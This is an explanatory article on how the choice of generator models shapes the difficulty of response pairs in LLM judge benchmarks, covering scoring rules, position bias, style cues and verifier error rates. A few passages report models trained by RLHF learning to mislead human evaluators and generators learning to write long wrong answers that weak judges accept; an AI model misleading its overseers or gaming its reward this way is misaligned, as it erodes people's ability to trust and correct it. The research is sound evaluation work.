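# How the choice of generator model affects the difficulty of response pairs in judge benchmarks

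## What a judge benchmark measures and how its pairs are made

A judge benchmark tests how well a language model can evaluate the work of other language models. The model under test, called the judge, usually reads a question and two responses to it and decides which response is better. The benchmark's builders know the right verdict in advance, so they can count how often the judge reaches it. The responses come from other models, called generators, and the choice of generators partly determines how hard the test is.

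Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. One use is ranking models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) lists the leaderboards Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 among the field's many pairwise evaluations. On such leaderboards, a judge compares two models' responses to each question, and the win rates determine the ranking. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates many answers to one problem and keeps the one the judge rates highest. Judges also provide a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on comparisons between responses, then train the generator to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

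A reward model gives each response a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formulation, in which two scores r₁ and r₂ translate into a probability that the first response is the better one:

P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

The probability that one response is preferred over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response about 88%. A reward model can be used as a judge by comparing the two scores. A verifier is another kind of judge, which labels a single response correct or incorrect.

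Judges need separate tests because their mistakes affect whatever relies on them, and developers can't infer a model's judging ability from its other test scores. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that less capable judges may accept long but wrong responses as correct, and a model in training then learns to write such responses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 misjudged answers to an elementary math problem that it could solve on its own. Across ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 approved a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials.

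### The four choices behind a pair

Building a response pair requires choosing a question, one or more generator models, a source for the label, and a rule for pairing responses.

A judge benchmark's questions constrain the rest of its design. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 open-ended, two-turn questions for MT-Bench, including a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which no answer key can grade. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started instead from 1,055 programming-contest problems, where a program either works or does not. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, because questions from well-known tests may already be in a model's training data.

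The next step is choosing the generators. MT-Bench used six, ranging from LLaMA-13B, a small base model not trained to follow instructions, to GPT-4. RewardBench 2 used 20. A generator's strength in a domain is its pass rate there, the share of questions it answers correctly, so a model can be strong at algebra and weak at law. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate the pass rate by sampling 64 responses per problem and averaging over the problems.

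The label records which response is better, and it can come from several places:

- **Human preference.** People read both responses and vote.
- **An answer key.** A program or a model compares the final answer with a known one.
- **Unit tests.** For code, the builders run the program. Jiang and colleagues count a response as good if it passes every test and bad if it fails any.
- **A planted error.** Someone damages a response on purpose, so the damaged one is worse by construction. For part of their factuality set, Malik and colleagues instructed models to make subtle factual errors.

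A natural error is a mistake that a model makes while trying to answer correctly, and much of the later discussion depends on whether planted errors resemble natural ones. No source of labels is free of errors. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *JudgeBench* that answer-key checks marked correct solutions as wrong because of small formatting differences, so they filtered those responses out. Malik and colleagues checked all of their math items by hand because extracting a final answer from free text is unreliable.

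Judge benchmarks group responses in different ways. Early reward-model tests such as *RewardBench* (2024) paired one chosen response with one rejected response for each prompt. RewardBench 2 mostly sets one correct response against three wrong ones, which lowers the score expected from random guessing from 50% to 25%. In JudgeBench, both responses in a pair come from the same model. Jiang and colleagues pick one passing and one failing response at random for each problem, and discard any problem on which the sampled responses all pass or all fail. Changing the generator therefore changes some of the problems too, because easy ones drop out when a very strong generator always passes them, and hard ones drop out when a weak generator always fails them.

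### Human preference as the label

MT-Bench (2023) used human preference as its standard. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of responses from the six models. Excluding ties, two people agreed with each other on 81% of votes, and GPT-4 agreed with people on 85%. On that evidence, GPT-4 was as good a judge as another human, which may be the highest standard available for questions of taste.

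Labels for individual pairs are less reliable. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the MT-Bench votes of the benchmark's authors with those of the outside experts they had recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order, so the disagreements have little effect on a leaderboard, at least with so few models. They do affect a test of judges, because it scores each pair separately. A judge that matched one group perfectly would lose points when scored against the other group's labels.

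Annotators' disagreements about taste matter less than their failure to notice that a response is wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one set of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of responses and another set mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also missed factual errors that the researchers found on careful reading, and they missed more of them when the response had an assertive tone.

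Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people misjudge model outputs under time pressure. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They misjudged over 40% of the question-answering outputs and 31.3% of the programs. After RLHF trained the generators to win evaluators' approval, the error rate rose to 45.7% on programs and reached 58.5%, worse than chance, in one of the two question-answering setups. Experts with more time would surely do better, but they are too expensive to label thousands of pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) likewise reports that human annotators may lack the expertise for many math and coding problems, and that language models labelled such conversations more reliably.

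For hard questions, Tan and colleagues labelled pairs by correctness alone instead of by preference, and Jiang and colleagues did the same for code. Most of the evidence about how generators affect difficulty comes from such benchmarks, because "harder to judge" has a clear meaning only when responses can be objectively correct or incorrect.

### Scoring a judge

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong responses it rejects. Wen and colleagues report the share of wrong outputs that people approved, which is the complement of the TNR. In one setup, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, so the TNR fell from 59.0% to 34.9%.

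Accuracy alone would be misleading here because it depends on how often the generator is right. A verifier that rejects every response is 80% accurate on a generator with a 20% pass rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and TNR, which is 50% for a verifier that either rejects or accepts every response.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response labelled better. It is closely related to balanced accuracy. Suppose a verifier reads the two members of a pair separately, and a coin decides whenever it accepts both or rejects both. Write V = 1 for accept and V = 0 for reject. Its expected score on the pair is ½(1 + V(correct) − V(wrong)), and the average over all pairs is

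½(1 + TPR − (1 − TNR)) = ½(TPR + TNR),

which is exactly the balanced accuracy. A judge that sees both responses side by side can do better than this, since it can notice where they diverge. But the identity brings out a weakness of pairwise scores. If a new generator writes wrong answers that are harder to reject and correct answers that are easier to accept, the two changes can cancel, and pairwise accuracy will hardly move.

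### Both orders, and what chance means

Many judges favour a response because of its position, which complicates scoring. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes an early version of its dataset in which the correct candidate always came first. Most judges scored a perfect 1.000 on it, which reflected only the order of the candidates.

Estimates of position bias vary widely. Among 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the departure from an even split between positions ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), and between 23.7% and 44.6% for the three open-weight judges that Jha ran. But Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that language-model judges released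 in 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the order was swapped. Part of this variation is due to better judges, and part is probably due to how similar the responses are. When Zheng and colleagues made deliberately similar pairs by sampling GPT-3.5 twice, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.

The usual remedy is to show every pair twice, with the order swapped. That leaves open how to combine the two verdicts. A strict rule gives credit only when the judge is right both times, and an averaging rule gives half credit for being right once. Three judges that know nothing at all fare very differently under them:

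| Judge | Strict: right in both orders | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a fresh coin for every verdict | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the response shown first | 0% | 50% |
| Picks one response at random, then sticks to it | 50% | 50% |

Under the strict rule, a judge must pick the better response in both orders to get a pair right. A judge that flips a coin each time does this with probability ½ × ½, or 25%. A judge that always picks the first response is right in one order and wrong in the other on every pair, so it scores 0%. A guessing judge gets 50% only if it picks the same response in both orders.

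JudgeBench uses the strict rule but makes an allowance for ties. One right verdict plus one tie counts as right, while two ties or two conflicting verdicts count as wrong. A judge that picked evenly at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would score a third. CodeJudgeBench does not allow ties, and it averages the two results, so a score of 55% on one benchmark is not equivalent to 55% on the other.

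Tan and colleagues call 50% the random-guessing baseline, and they describe GPT-4o, which scored 50.86% with a simple prompt, as no better than random guessing. This understates GPT-4o's performance, because it was right in both orders on about half the pairs, and random guessing would achieve that on only a quarter. In their appendix, Mistral-7B, a small open model, chose response A in 624 of 700 trials and scored 7.43%, which is close to the lowest possible score.

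If a judge gives no ties or invalid verdicts, it is right exactly once on every inconsistent pair, so its averaged score equals its strict score plus half the share of inconsistent pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge, a model fine-tuned for judging, scored 53.43% on JudgeBench and was inconsistent on 18.86% of pairs. Averaging the same verdicts would have given it 62.9%.

The strict rule also favors reward models over judges whose verdicts can depend on the order of the responses. A reward model scores each response separately, so order cannot affect its verdict and it loses no credit under the rule. Tan and colleagues report that a 27-billion-parameter reward model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.29%, but Claude received no credit for any pair on which it contradicted itself when the order changed.

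### The generator as the variable

MT-Bench results already suggested that the choice of generators matters. GPT-4's agreement with human voters rose from 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs far apart. The judge and the 80 questions were the same, so the choice of generators moved the score by almost 30 points. That result, though, concerns the gap between two generators and agreement with human taste. Zhou and colleagues claim more specifically that, on questions with a right answer, weak generators' errors are easier to detect than those of strong generators.

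Testing that claim takes some care, because changing the generator usually changes which questions survive and how the responses are written, as well as the mistakes they contain. Isolating the generator's effect requires keeping the questions, the source of the labels, the pairing rule and the scoring fixed.

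## What makes a wrong answer easy to reject

A stronger generator can make a benchmark's pairs harder through its mistakes or its writing style. The first step in separating these effects is to examine what a judge has to do to reject a particular wrong response.

The negative is the worse or wrong response in a pair. A negative is easy if its faults or style let a judge reject it without doing the work needed to evaluate the answer. For a math problem, that work is solving the problem or checking the steps, and for a summary, it is comparing each claim with the source text. An easy question does not by itself make a negative easy in this sense. Nearly any judge rejects "7 × 8 = 54", but it has to know the product to do so.

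A negative can be easy in three ways:

- It has visible faults. It contradicts itself, breaks the required format, or misses what the question asked for.
- Its style or length differs from the correct response's in a way that reveals which model wrote which. If the better model wrote the correct side of every pair, a judge can score well by picking whatever looks like the better model's work.
- It is about something else. A judge can reject it by matching topics.

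A wrong answer can be easy to reject because its mistakes are visible, its style differs from the correct answer's, or it is off topic. Only the first reason concerns the mistakes themselves. A style difference disappears if the same wrong answer is paired with a correct one in the same style, and an off-topic answer may contain no mistakes. So if pairs get harder when a stronger generator writes the wrong answers, the cause may be subtler mistakes or a style closer to that of the correct answers.

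### One question and three wrong answers

Take the question "How many integers x satisfy (x − 2)^(x + 3) = 1?"

An integer power equals 1 in three cases. The base can be 1, which gives x = 3. The exponent can be 0 with a nonzero base, which gives x = −3. The base can also be −1 with an even exponent, which gives x = 1, since (−1)^4 = 1. There are three such values of x, so the answer is three.

Each of the following responses gives the answer as two:

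| Wrong response | How it gets to two | What a judge must do to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | Finds x = 3, x = −3 and x = 1, then concludes that there are two solutions | Count the values it lists |
| Coherent, but misses a case | States that a power equals 1 only if the base is 1 or the exponent is 0, finds x = 3 and x = −3, and verifies both | Realize that a base of −1 can also work |
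| Correct solution with one altered line | Covers all three cases, but computes the exponent at x = 1 as 5, calls it odd and drops that case; the final count matches | Redo the small calculations until 1 + 3 = 5 turns up |

These responses end in the same wrong number, so an answer key can't distinguish them, but they are very different for a judge. A judge can easily reject the self-contradicting response without doing any algebra. Rejecting the altered solution takes patience but little insight, because it lists every case the judge needs to consider and its only error is in a sum.

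The coherent response is the hardest of the three to reject. All of its calculations are correct and both of its solutions work, so a judge that only checks arithmetic will accept it. Its one false statement is the rule it starts from, which leaves out a case. A judge that would have overlooked that case when solving the problem itself will probably overlook it here too.

All three are easier to reject when the judge also sees the correct solution. The altered copy differs from it in one place, so the judge only has to check that sum. The coherent response omits a case that the correct solution spells out, and the judge can quickly confirm that (−1)^4 = 1. A verifier reads a single response, so it can't make these comparisons.

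A strong style gap can make a wrong answer easy to reject, however subtle its error. Suppose a small model wrote a coherent but wrong response as one run-on line, and a large model wrote the correct one with neat steps and a boxed answer. A judge could then pick the correct response without reading the math.

### Machine-written endings

Style gaps were a problem for benchmarks before language models were commonly used as judges. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. A model reads a caption and chooses among four endings. In most questions, the correct ending is the real next caption, and an LSTM, an older and weaker type of language model, wrote the other three.

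Zellers and colleagues knew that machine-written text might be recognizable, so they generated 1,023 endings per caption and filtered them. They trained classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones using only stylistic features, such as length and the use of common words. They then replaced the generated endings that the classifiers detected with ones the classifiers misclassified as real, and repeated the process. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. On the finished dataset, the best question-answering model scored 59.2% and people scored 88%. The researchers warned that subtle artifacts probably remained because the filters were purely stylistic.

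BERT, a pretrained language model, soon reached 86.7% on SWAG, a benchmark in which a model chooses the ending that best follows a video caption. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, hid the captions and trained BERT on the endings alone. It still got 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words of every ending, it got 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored with the captions shown and the words in order.

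Some of the 74.8% may come from endings that are absurd in any context, which is a visible fault rather than a style. But shuffling the words destroys most of the sense, so the 60.4% comes mainly from the LSTM's style and word choice, which BERT had learned to recognize.

The researchers then tested whether a better generator would fix this. They reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, once on the LSTM's endings and once on endings from OpenAI's original GPT. BERT's accuracy never dropped below roughly 75% on the LSTM's endings, however long the filtering ran, but it dropped below 30% on GPT's. Both runs used the same type of caption and the same filter, so the difference came from the generator.

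HellaSwag, the resulting dataset, uses wrong endings that GPT wrote for video captions and how-to articles. The largest BERT model scored 47.3%, while people scored 95.6%. People still found most of the wrong endings ridiculous, such as one that advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. The stronger generator had made the questions much harder for machines mostly by removing the stylistic cues that marked wrong endings.

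Two complications also apply to judge benchmarks. First, the filter kept endings that fooled BERT, so BERT's low score is partly a result of that selection. When a smaller BERT did the filtering on the how-to articles, the larger one reached 63%. Second, many of GPT's endings for the video captions were perfectly plausible, so people initially scored only 60%. Human reviewers replaced the realistic endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94%. A response labeled as wrong may therefore be hard to reject because it is actually a good answer.

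### Strong models paired with weak ones

In *RewardBench*'s easy chat pairs, one generator is much stronger than the other. In the AlpacaEval Easy subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and Alpaca 7B, an early and much smaller chat model, wrote the rejected one. AlpacaEval Hard pairs Tülu 2 70B with OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. Two more subsets pair MT-Bench responses rated far apart (10 against 1, or 9 against 2–5). The Chat Hard section has MT-Bench pairs with closer ratings (7–8 against 5–6), along with pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark designed to fool judges.

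Of the 20 best open models on the leaderboard in the 2024 paper, 18 scored above 90% on Chat. The same 20 scored between 47.1% and 76.8% on Chat Hard, where guessing gives 50%. The reward model with the best Chat score, 99.4%, scored 65.1% on Chat Hard.

Chat and Chat Hard differ in many ways, so the gap between them doesn't isolate a cause. The MT-Bench pairs allow a better comparison because the questions and the pool of generators stay the same and mainly the gap in ratings changes. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 96.4% on the widest gap, 95.0% on the middle one and 75.7% on the narrowest. The narrowest group has only 37 pairs, so its standard error is about 7 points, but the drop is larger than that. The drop doesn't show which cue the judge lost, though responses with closer ratings probably have fewer glaring faults and more similar styles.

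The AlpacaEval Length subset pairs chosen responses from Llama 2 Chat 70B with rejected responses from Guanaco 13B, and the two sets have the same average length. GPT-4o fell from 100% on AlpacaEval Easy to 89.5% on this subset, and Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 98.5% to 80.5%. A small OpenAssistant reward model fell from 99.0% to 41.1%, apparently because it relied on length or something correlated with it. Other reward models' scores barely fell, and more than ten judges stayed above 90%. The two subsets also use different generators, so length doesn't account for all of the drop.

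AlpacaEval Hard was easy for both GPT-4o, which scored 97.9%, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which scored 99.5%. A smaller nominal gap between generators does not make pairs difficult if a judge can still recognize the better response at a glance.

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of that drop comes from comparing one correct response against three wrong ones, not from harder negatives. A judge that wins 90% of single comparisons would win all three 0.9³ = 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Because all three involve the same correct response, the format's real effect is likely smaller than 17 points, though still above zero.

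### Correct answers to something else

A wrong answer can be easy to reject, even when its text is flawless, if it is about a different topic. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) examined whether models that write well can also pick the right answer from a set of candidates. In one task, XSUM, models chose the correct summary of a news article. In the easy version, the wrong candidates were human-written summaries of other articles, and GPT-4 scored 100%. These candidates contained no errors and came from the same kind of author as the right answer, but a judge could reject them by topic alone.

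In the hard version, the researchers replaced up to two entities in the article, such as names, with others of the same type from the same article. GPT-4 then summarized the altered article, producing a fluent summary on the right topic with one or two wrong details. GPT-4's accuracy as a judge fell to 19%, while people remained accurate.

A score of 19% is lower than random guessing would give with five candidates or fewer, so GPT-4 seems to have preferred the wrong summaries rather than been unable to tell them apart. A likely reason is that people wrote the correct summaries and GPT-4 wrote the hard negatives. In the same study, crowdworkers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, citing greater length, more elegant style and more information, among other reasons.

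So the hard version removed the topic cue but also introduced a style gap that favored the wrong candidate. The 81-point fall reflects both changes, and comparing the two versions doesn't show how much each contributed. An intermediate version comes closer to isolating the error, because the researchers swapped up to two entities directly in the human-written summary and left its style unchanged. *The Generative AI Paradox* describes GPT-4's performance as declining gradually as the candidates got harder. It also reports that models made the most mistakes on long and difficult material, so document length matters too.

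### When the stronger model writes the wrong side

If style can reveal a wrong answer, it should also be able to hide one. Pairs would then be harder when a weak generator writes the correct response and a stronger generator writes the incorrect one. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, which contains pairs of this kind.

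LLMBar has 419 pairs, each with one response that follows the instruction and one that does not. A set of 100, called Natural, comes from existing preference data, which the researchers edited so that one response is objectively better. The other 319 are adversarial. The largest adversarial subset, Neighbor, has 134 pairs, and the researchers built them in four steps:

1. They took an instruction and found a similar but distinct one in the same dataset.
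2. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a weak model, answered the original instruction. This is the correct response.
3. The negative is the dataset's existing answer to the *other* instruction. Depending on the dataset, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT or a person wrote it.
4. They kept only pairs that tended to fool ChatGPT. Four ChatGPT-based judges read each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded it if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked and edited the rest by hand.

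The wrong response is therefore usually the more polished one, because the stronger writer produced it. In a second subset, GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction and ChatGPT answered it. In a third, GPTOut, GPT-4 was asked to write a response that looked good but was unhelpful or incorrect. It mostly failed, producing responses that were either correct or obviously wrong. *RewardBench* describes the responses in LLMBar's adversarial pairs as similar in style, for example because they come from the same version of GPT-4. That description doesn't fit Neighbor, whose pairs Zeng and colleagues say they designed to differ in polish.

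With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of Natural pairs and 64.2% of Neighbor pairs. One reward model's accuracy fell from 68.0% on Natural pairs to 17.9% on Neighbor pairs. Pairs of human experts, however, agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial items, so a reader who compares the response with the instruction can easily see the fault.

*RewardBench* ran many judges on both its own chat pairs and LLMBar's, which puts the two arrangements side by side. The figures are percentages correct, and guessing gives 50% throughout:

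| Judge | AlpacaEval Easy: stronger model wrote the correct side | AlpacaEval Length: same, with equal average length | LLMBar Neighbor: weaker model usually wrote the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (reward model, 8B) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 99.0 | 96.8 | 70.9 |
| Starling-RM 34B | 99.0 | 92.6 | 31.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98.5 | 80.5 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.5 | 82.1 | 14.9 |
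| OpenAssistant reward model | 99.0 | 41.1 | 5.2 |

These judges score almost the same on AlpacaEval Easy but range from 5% to 71% on Neighbor. A judge that always chose the response that looked like a stronger model's work would score close to 100% in the first column and close to 0% in the last, and the OpenAssistant model comes close to this pattern. Its score of 5.2% is too far below 50% to come from guessing. It also got all 37 close MT-Bench pairs right and all 47 GPTOut pairs wrong.

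Neighbor contains only pairs on which ChatGPT-based judges did badly. GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to the same family of models, so this filtering partly explains its score of 14.9%. It will also lower the scores of other judges with similar preferences. The low scores therefore reflect the filtering as well as the authorship of the responses, and the effect of a reversed style gap can't be isolated without the unfiltered pairs.

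The scores on such pairs also do not rank judges by general ability. Tülu 2 DPO 7B is a small chat model, which *RewardBench* scores using the probabilities it assigns to each response. It beat Claude 3 Sonnet by 42 points on Neighbor but scored 25.0% on GPTInst, where Claude 3 Sonnet scored 57.1%. Different judges evidently respond to different surface features.

A difference in style can also inadvertently lead a judge to prefer the incorrect answer. One set of math pairs in *RewardBench* matches human-written reference solutions with incorrect solutions from a language model. The OpenAssistant model got 4.3% of these pairs right. GPT-4o got 72.5%, although it scored above 93% on every set of code pairs in the benchmark, where the correct and buggy programs often differ by only a token or two. The paper acknowledges that formats in the reasoning section may contain spurious correlations.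 Pairs that match human solutions with model-written errors may therefore measure a judge's preference for model-written text instead of its mathematical judgment.

The best sign that style was distracting the judges on LLMBar, and that they could do the task, is how GPT-4's score changed with the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues added a few general rules, such as to prioritize whether the response honestly carries out the instruction, its score on Neighbor rose from 64.2% to 78.7%. It reached 85.4% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and a reference answer before judging. With the rules in place, asking it to reason before giving a verdict lowered its score to 75.0%, and the researchers observed that the reasoning often leaned further toward the more polished response.

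## Whether stronger generators make errors that judges miss

A verifier reads one response at a time, so it can't pick the correct one by comparing styles. This makes verifiers useful for testing whether strong generators' mistakes are themselves harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test of this.

The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each of the fifteen models served as both generator and verifier, giving 225 combinations. The 2,347 math problems range from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. There are also 1,196 multiple-choice questions that test college-level knowledge and 901 that test reasoning, using short passages, formal logic and graduate-level science.

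Each generator answered every question 64 times. For math, a program compared the final answers with the answer key, and other programs and two language models looked for correct answers it had missed. The verifiers judged eight of each generator's responses to each question, half of them correct where possible. A verifier saw the question and one response, but not the answer key, and wrote an explanation before giving a verdict.

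### Comparing errors on the same questions

A strong generator errs mostly on hard questions, while a weak one also errs on easy questions. That difference alone could make the strong generator's errors look harder to catch. Suppose a verifier rejects 80% of wrong answers to easy questions and 40% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever generator produced them. If a weak generator's errors are split equally between easy and hard questions, the verifier's TNR on them is 60%. If a strong generator errs only on hard questions, the TNR is 40%, and the 20-point gap is due entirely to question difficulty.

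To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues computed TNR only on questions that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once. For each question, they drew one wrong response per generator, so that every generator contributed equally, and they averaged the results of eight such draws. For TPR, they kept the questions that every generator had answered correctly at least once.

The filter removes every question that the strongest generators never get wrong, so the resulting TNRs leave out many of the weak generators' errors on easy questions.

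The filter also doesn't remove questions with wrong answer keys, and may even concentrate them. If the key is wrong, the true answer counts as an error, so nearly every generator will appear to have erred and the question will pass the filter. A verifier that accepts the true answer is then marked wrong. This would happen most often with strong generators, because they give the true answer most often. The effect could matter among easy questions, where a strong model's only recorded errors may come from wrong keys.

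### How far error detection falls

Verifiers accepted most correct responses from nearly all generators. Their true positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest generators. Their true negative rate, the share of wrong responses they rejected, changed much more, falling steeply as generators got stronger. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found the same general pattern in all three domains and for nearly all verifiers.

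TNR still fell as generators got stronger when the researchers changed the verifier or its prompt. They prompted Qwen2.5-72B to solve the problem before judging and, in a separate test, to grade the solution step by step. They repeated the math experiments with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. They also tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" modes, which write a long chain of thought before the verdict. The decline was apparently less steep for the reasoning models.

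The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 may overstate the effect of strength, because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family and Llama-3.1-8B does not. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verifiers tend to accept wrong answers from their own family. Even across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more like the generator's. But family resemblance can't explain the whole pattern, because only six of the fifteen models in Zhou and colleagues' study are Qwen models and TNR fell for nearly all fifteen.

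A low TNR limits how much a verifier can improve a generator's output. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, a verifier accepts 90% of its correct responses, and the system discards whatever the verifier rejects. The share of correct responses among those that remain is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − TNR)).

With a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.68, filtering raises the share of correct responses from 60% to 81%. With a TNR of 0.17, it raises the share to only 62%. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on 181 fairly easy math problems, using GPT-4o as the filter. Filtering shrank Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5, because GPT-4o removed more of the weaker model's errors. A strong verifier also had less of an advantage over a weak one when the generator was strong.

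### What the drop does to a response pair

These results concern single responses, but they also predict scores on pairs. For a verifier that judges each response separately, with a coin to break ties, pairwise accuracy equals balanced accuracy, (TPR + TNR)/2. Assume a TPR of 0.9 for both generators in the Qwen2.5-72B example, and treat the two verdicts on each pair as independent. The possible outcomes are then:

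| Verdicts on the pair | Llama-3.1-8B wrote both (TNR 0.68) | Qwen3-32B wrote both (TNR 0.17) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the correct response, rejects the wrong one | 61.2% | 15.3% |
| Accepts both | 28.8% | 74.7% |
| Rejects both | 6.8% | 1.7% |
| Rejects the correct response, accepts the wrong one | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| **Pairwise accuracy, with a coin for ties** | **79.0%** | **53.5%** |

Changing the generator lowers the verifier's score by 25.5 points, to barely above chance. The verifier rarely prefers the wrong response outright. On three quarters of the Qwen3-32B pairs, it accepts both responses, and a coin flip picks between them. The judges on LLMBar, by contrast, scored far below 50% because they preferred the more polished response.

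A judge that reads both responses together should do better than 53.5%, since it can see where they differ.

The size of the drop depends on the assumed TPR. If TPR rises from 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.95 for Qwen3-32B, in line with the general trend, the two pairwise scores become 76.5% and 56%, and the drop shrinks from 25.5 points to 20.5.

In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether AI agents had completed their tasks. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct work (TPR) and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of incorrect work (TNR). Verifiers this strict lose most of their points by rejecting correct work, so a generator's subtle errors can't be their main problem.

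### Question difficulty mainly affects the correct responses

Zhou and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by the average pass rate of all fifteen generators and sorted the questions by difficulty into four equal groups. In their main experiments, TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, but TNR, the share of wrong answers that judges caught, showed no clear trend.

A likely reason is that verifiers often solve the question themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Two of the six balls Bob chooses from are the color Alice moved, so the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the response. GPT-4.1-mini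 examined GPT-4o's explanations and found solving mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

This tendency can push a verifier's balanced accuracy below the 50% expected by chance. Suppose a verifier always picks a wrong option on a three-option question. It rejects every correct response, so its TPR is 0. If a generator's wrong answers divide evenly between the two wrong options, the verifier accepts the half that match its own answer, so its TNR is 50%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%. Verifiers did fall below 50% on hard reasoning questions, and the wrong answers they accepted were not necessarily subtle.

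Some of the "correct" responses that verifiers rejected may also have deserved rejection. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of 3,400 step-by-step math solutions in which people marked the errors. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a flawed step rose from 3.5% in the easiest subset to 51.8% in the hardest. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as correct if its final answer was right, so a verifier that rejected one for a real flaw in its reasoning would be marked wrong. This would happen more often on hard problems.

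The two reasoning models are exceptions to the finding that difficulty leaves TNR unchanged. In all three domains, they rejected a larger share of wrong answers as questions got easier. The shared-question filter is essential for these models, since a strong generator's errors would otherwise look harder to detect just because they come from harder questions.

### Why coherent mistakes get through

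Zhou and colleagues propose that weak generators make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong generators make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. They illustrate this with two wrong answers to the same question, both judged by Qwen2.5-72B.

Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the problem is to find the probability that the sum of their numbers is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both choose 2, with probability 1/36, or if both choose odd primes, with probability 25/36. The total is 26/36, or 13/18.

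Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including that 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum, but then added that case to the total anyway and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the response.

GPT-4o stated that both numbers must be odd, which overlooks the case where both people choose 2. The rest of its solution follows correctly from that statement and ends at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false statement in its explanation and accepted the response. Qwen2.5-72B had solved the same question correctly while judging Llama-3.1-8B's answer, so here it apparently followed GPT-4o's argument instead of working out the cases itself.

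To see whether the example was typical, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong responses for three surface errors: self-contradiction, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and failure to give a final answer. The share with these errors fell as generator strength rose, as the proposed explanation predicts.

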